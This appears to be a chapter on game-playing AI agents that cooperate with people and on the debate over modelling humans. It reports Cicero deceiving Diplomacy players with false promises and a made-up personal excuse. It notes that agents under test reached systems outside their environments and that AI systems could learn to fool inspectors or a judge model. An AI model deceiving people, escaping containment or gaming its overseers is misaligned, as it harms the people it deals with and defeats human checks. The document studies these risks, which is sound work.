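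2. They train a new agent to work with all 96 of these partners, whose weights no longer change.

Agents with different starting weights develop different habits, such as passing on the left or on the right. Early versions of these agents stand in for unskilled players. When the training pool included the early versions, the new agent and a cloned human player it had not trained with delivered 10.6 soups per episode, compared with 4.7 when the pool contained only fully trained partners.

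Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people, each of whom played with every type of agent. The Fictitious Co-Play agent scored higher than both the self-play agent and the agent trained with a human clone, and people preferred it as a partner. This shows that an agent can learn to cooperate well with people without any recordings of them. However, the recordings covered only five games per kitchen, and the clone had learned from half of them, so a better model of people might have changed the result.

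The method also assumes that the partner wants what the score rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where making onion soup is the best strategy. If a person dislikes onions and starts making tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions and ruins the soup. All of its practice partners tried to maximise the score, so it had not learned to notice such a preference. The paper proposes adding partners with various preferences to the pool, including some that lower the score.

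Later work tried to make the training partners differ more in their habits. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. With one agent, CoMeDi, they scored higher than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner. This is only weak evidence that CoMeDi is a better partner than an expert, because so few people took part and the p-value was 0.045.

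### Working out what a partner is building

In Overcooked, both players know they are making soup. In an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant share a reward, but at first only the person knows what it is. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets such a game in a Minecraft-like world of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The person sees a transparent blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to help build the house without seeing the blueprint. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

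The person and the assistant together gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each wrong one. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. When the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, it helped slightly more. But they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could gain by preventing the person from building and then placing the blocks itself.

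AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it:

1. A network looks at everything both players have done and predicts which block belongs in each location. It also predicts the person's next action.
2. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate what might happen next and estimate the reward for each action.
3. The assistant acts, watches the person's response and predicts again.

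If the network estimates a 70% chance that a stone block belongs in a particular corner, placing one there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait until the person's actions make the plan clearer.

The assistant also needs a simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people, cloned them, and compared several simulated people with the real ones:

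| Simulated person | Loss when predicting people building alone | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 12.23 | 99% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% |
| Clone with human-anchored search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first model does worse than guessing, since giving each of the game's roughly 20,000 possible actions the same probability would produce a loss of 9.9. The clone predicts single actions best, but its small errors add up and it builds far too slowly. Adding human-anchored search, the method that Jacob and colleagues used for chess and Go, makes each prediction slightly worse but the overall pace much more realistic, so the researchers chose this version for training.

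Working with this simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 245 to 179. Another assistant, trained to imitate an expert human helper, built only 3%.

Real participants then built the same house five times, first for practice, then alone and with three different helpers in random order. They rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. Participants particularly liked how it responded to corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and after the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

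To respond to one correction, the assistant had to infer what it meant for the rest of the house, which required more than predicting the next block. But the researchers had assigned the blueprint, so the assistant was working out which house someone had been told to build. It did not learn why a person might want a house or whether they might change their mind.

### Cicero and the promises of Diplomacy

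In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and no rule forces them to keep a promise. Meta's researchers described Cicero, an agent that plays the game and negotiates in English, in *Science*, in 2022. It repeats four steps as messages arrive:

1. It predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversation, starting from a policy trained on human games.
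2. Human-anchored search adjusts these predictions and chooses Cicero's own moves.
3. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 online games writes a message that fits the moves Cicero plans to make and those it wants from the recipient.
4. Filters discard messages that make no sense or would harm Cicero's position.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double the human players' average, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. It had learned from human games and stayed close to human play when planning, so it could use strategies that human allies would understand.

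In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), other researchers tested how much of Cicero's success came from negotiation. They ran 24 games in which people filled 69 of the 168 seats and copies of Cicero filled the rest. Cicero won 20 games. With that many copies playing, it should have won about 14 even if all the players had been equally good. The difference is still unlikely to be chance, and the copies also finished with more territory on average than the people did.

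To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded people's intended moves before negotiations began. They concluded that Cicero was much better at strategy than at changing people's minds. People could usually tell which players were Cicero, especially if they had encountered it before.

Meta had presented Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this with examples from Cicero's games. In one, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to attack the North Sea, then assured England that it would help defend the same waters. In another, it attacked Russia after making a non-aggression agreement. When a player asked why it had been absent, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

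The evidence that Cicero deceived England is stronger than the evidence that it deceived Russia. Cicero makes new plans as a conversation continues, so its message to Russia may have matched its plan at the time and become false later. That explanation is much less convincing for the North Sea, where Cicero had already agreed to the attack before it reassured England. *AI Deception* describes this reassurance as a promise that Cicero never intended to keep. Researchers could check this by comparing the message with the moves Cicero was planning at the time.

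Cicero's excuse about a girlfriend has a simpler explanation. Its language model learned to write what a human player would write, and a person might well give that excuse. An agent that imitates people's statements about themselves will say false things even if no part of it plans to deceive anyone. The effect on the other player may be the same as that of a deliberate lie, since a person who believes the excuse has more reason to think Cicero is human.

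*AI Deception* also argues that repeated deception helped Cicero to an overwhelming victory in the North Sea game. That may be true, but *More Victories, Less Cooperation* gives reason to think Cicero could have won through better moves alone.

### What containment protects

A chess network can only output moves, so the worst it can do is lose a game. Agents that control a keyboard and mouse are harder to contain, because the same inputs that play a game can also open a browser. What else such an agent can reach depends on the computer it runs on, not the game. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents under test had reached real systems outside their test environments.

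Even perfectly isolating the program would not protect the people who play with it. Someone who lost an ally to Cicero lost only a game, but she had also spent several hours talking with what she thought was a person. People who agree to play Diplomacy accept that other players may lie about their moves, but they haven't clearly agreed to be told false stories about those players' lives or to talk to a program.

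What an agent learns about players can also be used outside the game. A program can recognise a player from a few chess games, and it can learn far more from message logs. Strouse and colleagues mention privacy as one reason to train without human data.

### Do people behave the same way outside games?

The features that make games safe also make them unlike much of life. Mistakes have minor consequences, so players take risks that they would avoid with their own money. Episodes repeat, so players can try a strategy just to see what happens. The rules also permit behaviour that people would resent elsewhere, so an agent that learned from Diplomacy how people react to betrayal might conclude that it barely bothers them and that they will negotiate again the next evening.

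Few experiments test whether a model of a player applies outside the game it was built from. Luo and colleagues find that evaluation is most standardised for agents that play a single well-defined game, while models of players have been validated much less. They argue that developers who reuse such a model need new evidence for each new game and group of players. These studies also had few participants, many of them online workers paid for short sessions. In a direct test, the same people would complete a game and a comparable real task, and researchers would check whether a model trained on their play could predict what they did in the real task.

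Methods may transfer more easily than what an agent learned about particular people. For example, asking people to compare clips became a basis for training chatbots with human feedback, where people compare pairs of written answers. Developers reused the procedure but still had to collect new judgements.

### The case against modelling people

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that learning an accurate, general model of people could make an advanced AI system more dangerous. Their definition of human models includes models of what people approve of and systems that imitate human thinking or behaviour.

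Their main concern is that such a system's work would be harder to check. They imagine an AI system designing a city's transport network. If it knows a lot about transport and little about people, a design that looks good to inspectors probably is good. But if it has learned what inspectors approve of, it may produce a design that only looks good.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of approved designs are good. If the system learns to make bad designs appealing, and inspectors approve 80% of the bad ones, only 53% of approved designs are good. The robot hand in front of the camera is a small example of the same problem.

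Kumar and Garrabrant's second concern is programming errors. A mistake that reverses the goal of a system that solves abstract puzzles will make it solve them badly, but the same mistake in a system with a detailed account of what people value could make it pursue what they least want. A good model of people also makes it easier to manipulate them, and anyone wanting to coerce the system could threaten the things its model identifies as important to people. Finally, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might have experiences that matter morally. It might also contain something that pursues goals of its own, though they think human modelling makes this only slightly more likely.

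Cicero is the clearest example of the manipulation problem among these game agents. To cooperate with England, it must predict where England will move and how England will respond to a message. It needs no separate ability to betray England, because the same predictions show when England will be undefended and which reassurance might keep it that way.

### Replies to the argument

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models would be difficult. Even the task of designing a transport network contains information about people, because they will use it. Instructions that leave people out tend to omit things people care about, and it is unclear how a system that knows nothing about human values would help bring about a good future. They ask for more research on systems without human models alongside existing work.

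In a conversation published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the Overcooked study, agreed that modelling people brings a system closer to manipulating them. But he argued that people also need to supervise how a system reasons, and that a system will learn about its supervisors from their feedback. Avoiding human models would mean giving up much of that supervision, and the supervision might do more for safety than keeping the system ignorant of people.

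He also argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. A system for studying physics would need little information about people, even if people trained it, while one for selling products would need a lot, however it was trained. He therefore favoured directing AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing.

Much of their disagreement is about how well people can supervise a system's reasoning. Garrabrant thought that researchers might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, but he had little hope that they could tell whether it was modelling people to help them or to manipulate them. Shah was more optimistic. He also doubted that developers could easily build systems that reason well without learning from people, though he accepted that it was possible in some areas of science.

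Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's reward depends on the person's real goal rather than their approval. This is true in their building game, where the program can compare the house with the blueprint, but outside the game there is usually no blueprint. For chatbots, they propose that a second language model judge whether the assistant has completed a written task. The assistant could then get more reward by fooling the judge, so the problem Kumar and Garrabrant describe would return unless the judge was very hard to fool.

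Fictitious Co-Play gives some support to the opposite approach, since its agent became a good partner without any human data. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI system trained in a computer-generated world is less likely to develop human models than one trained on people's writing and videos. But the agent didn't need a human model because the score already defined success, and it kept adding onions when its partner wanted tomato soup.
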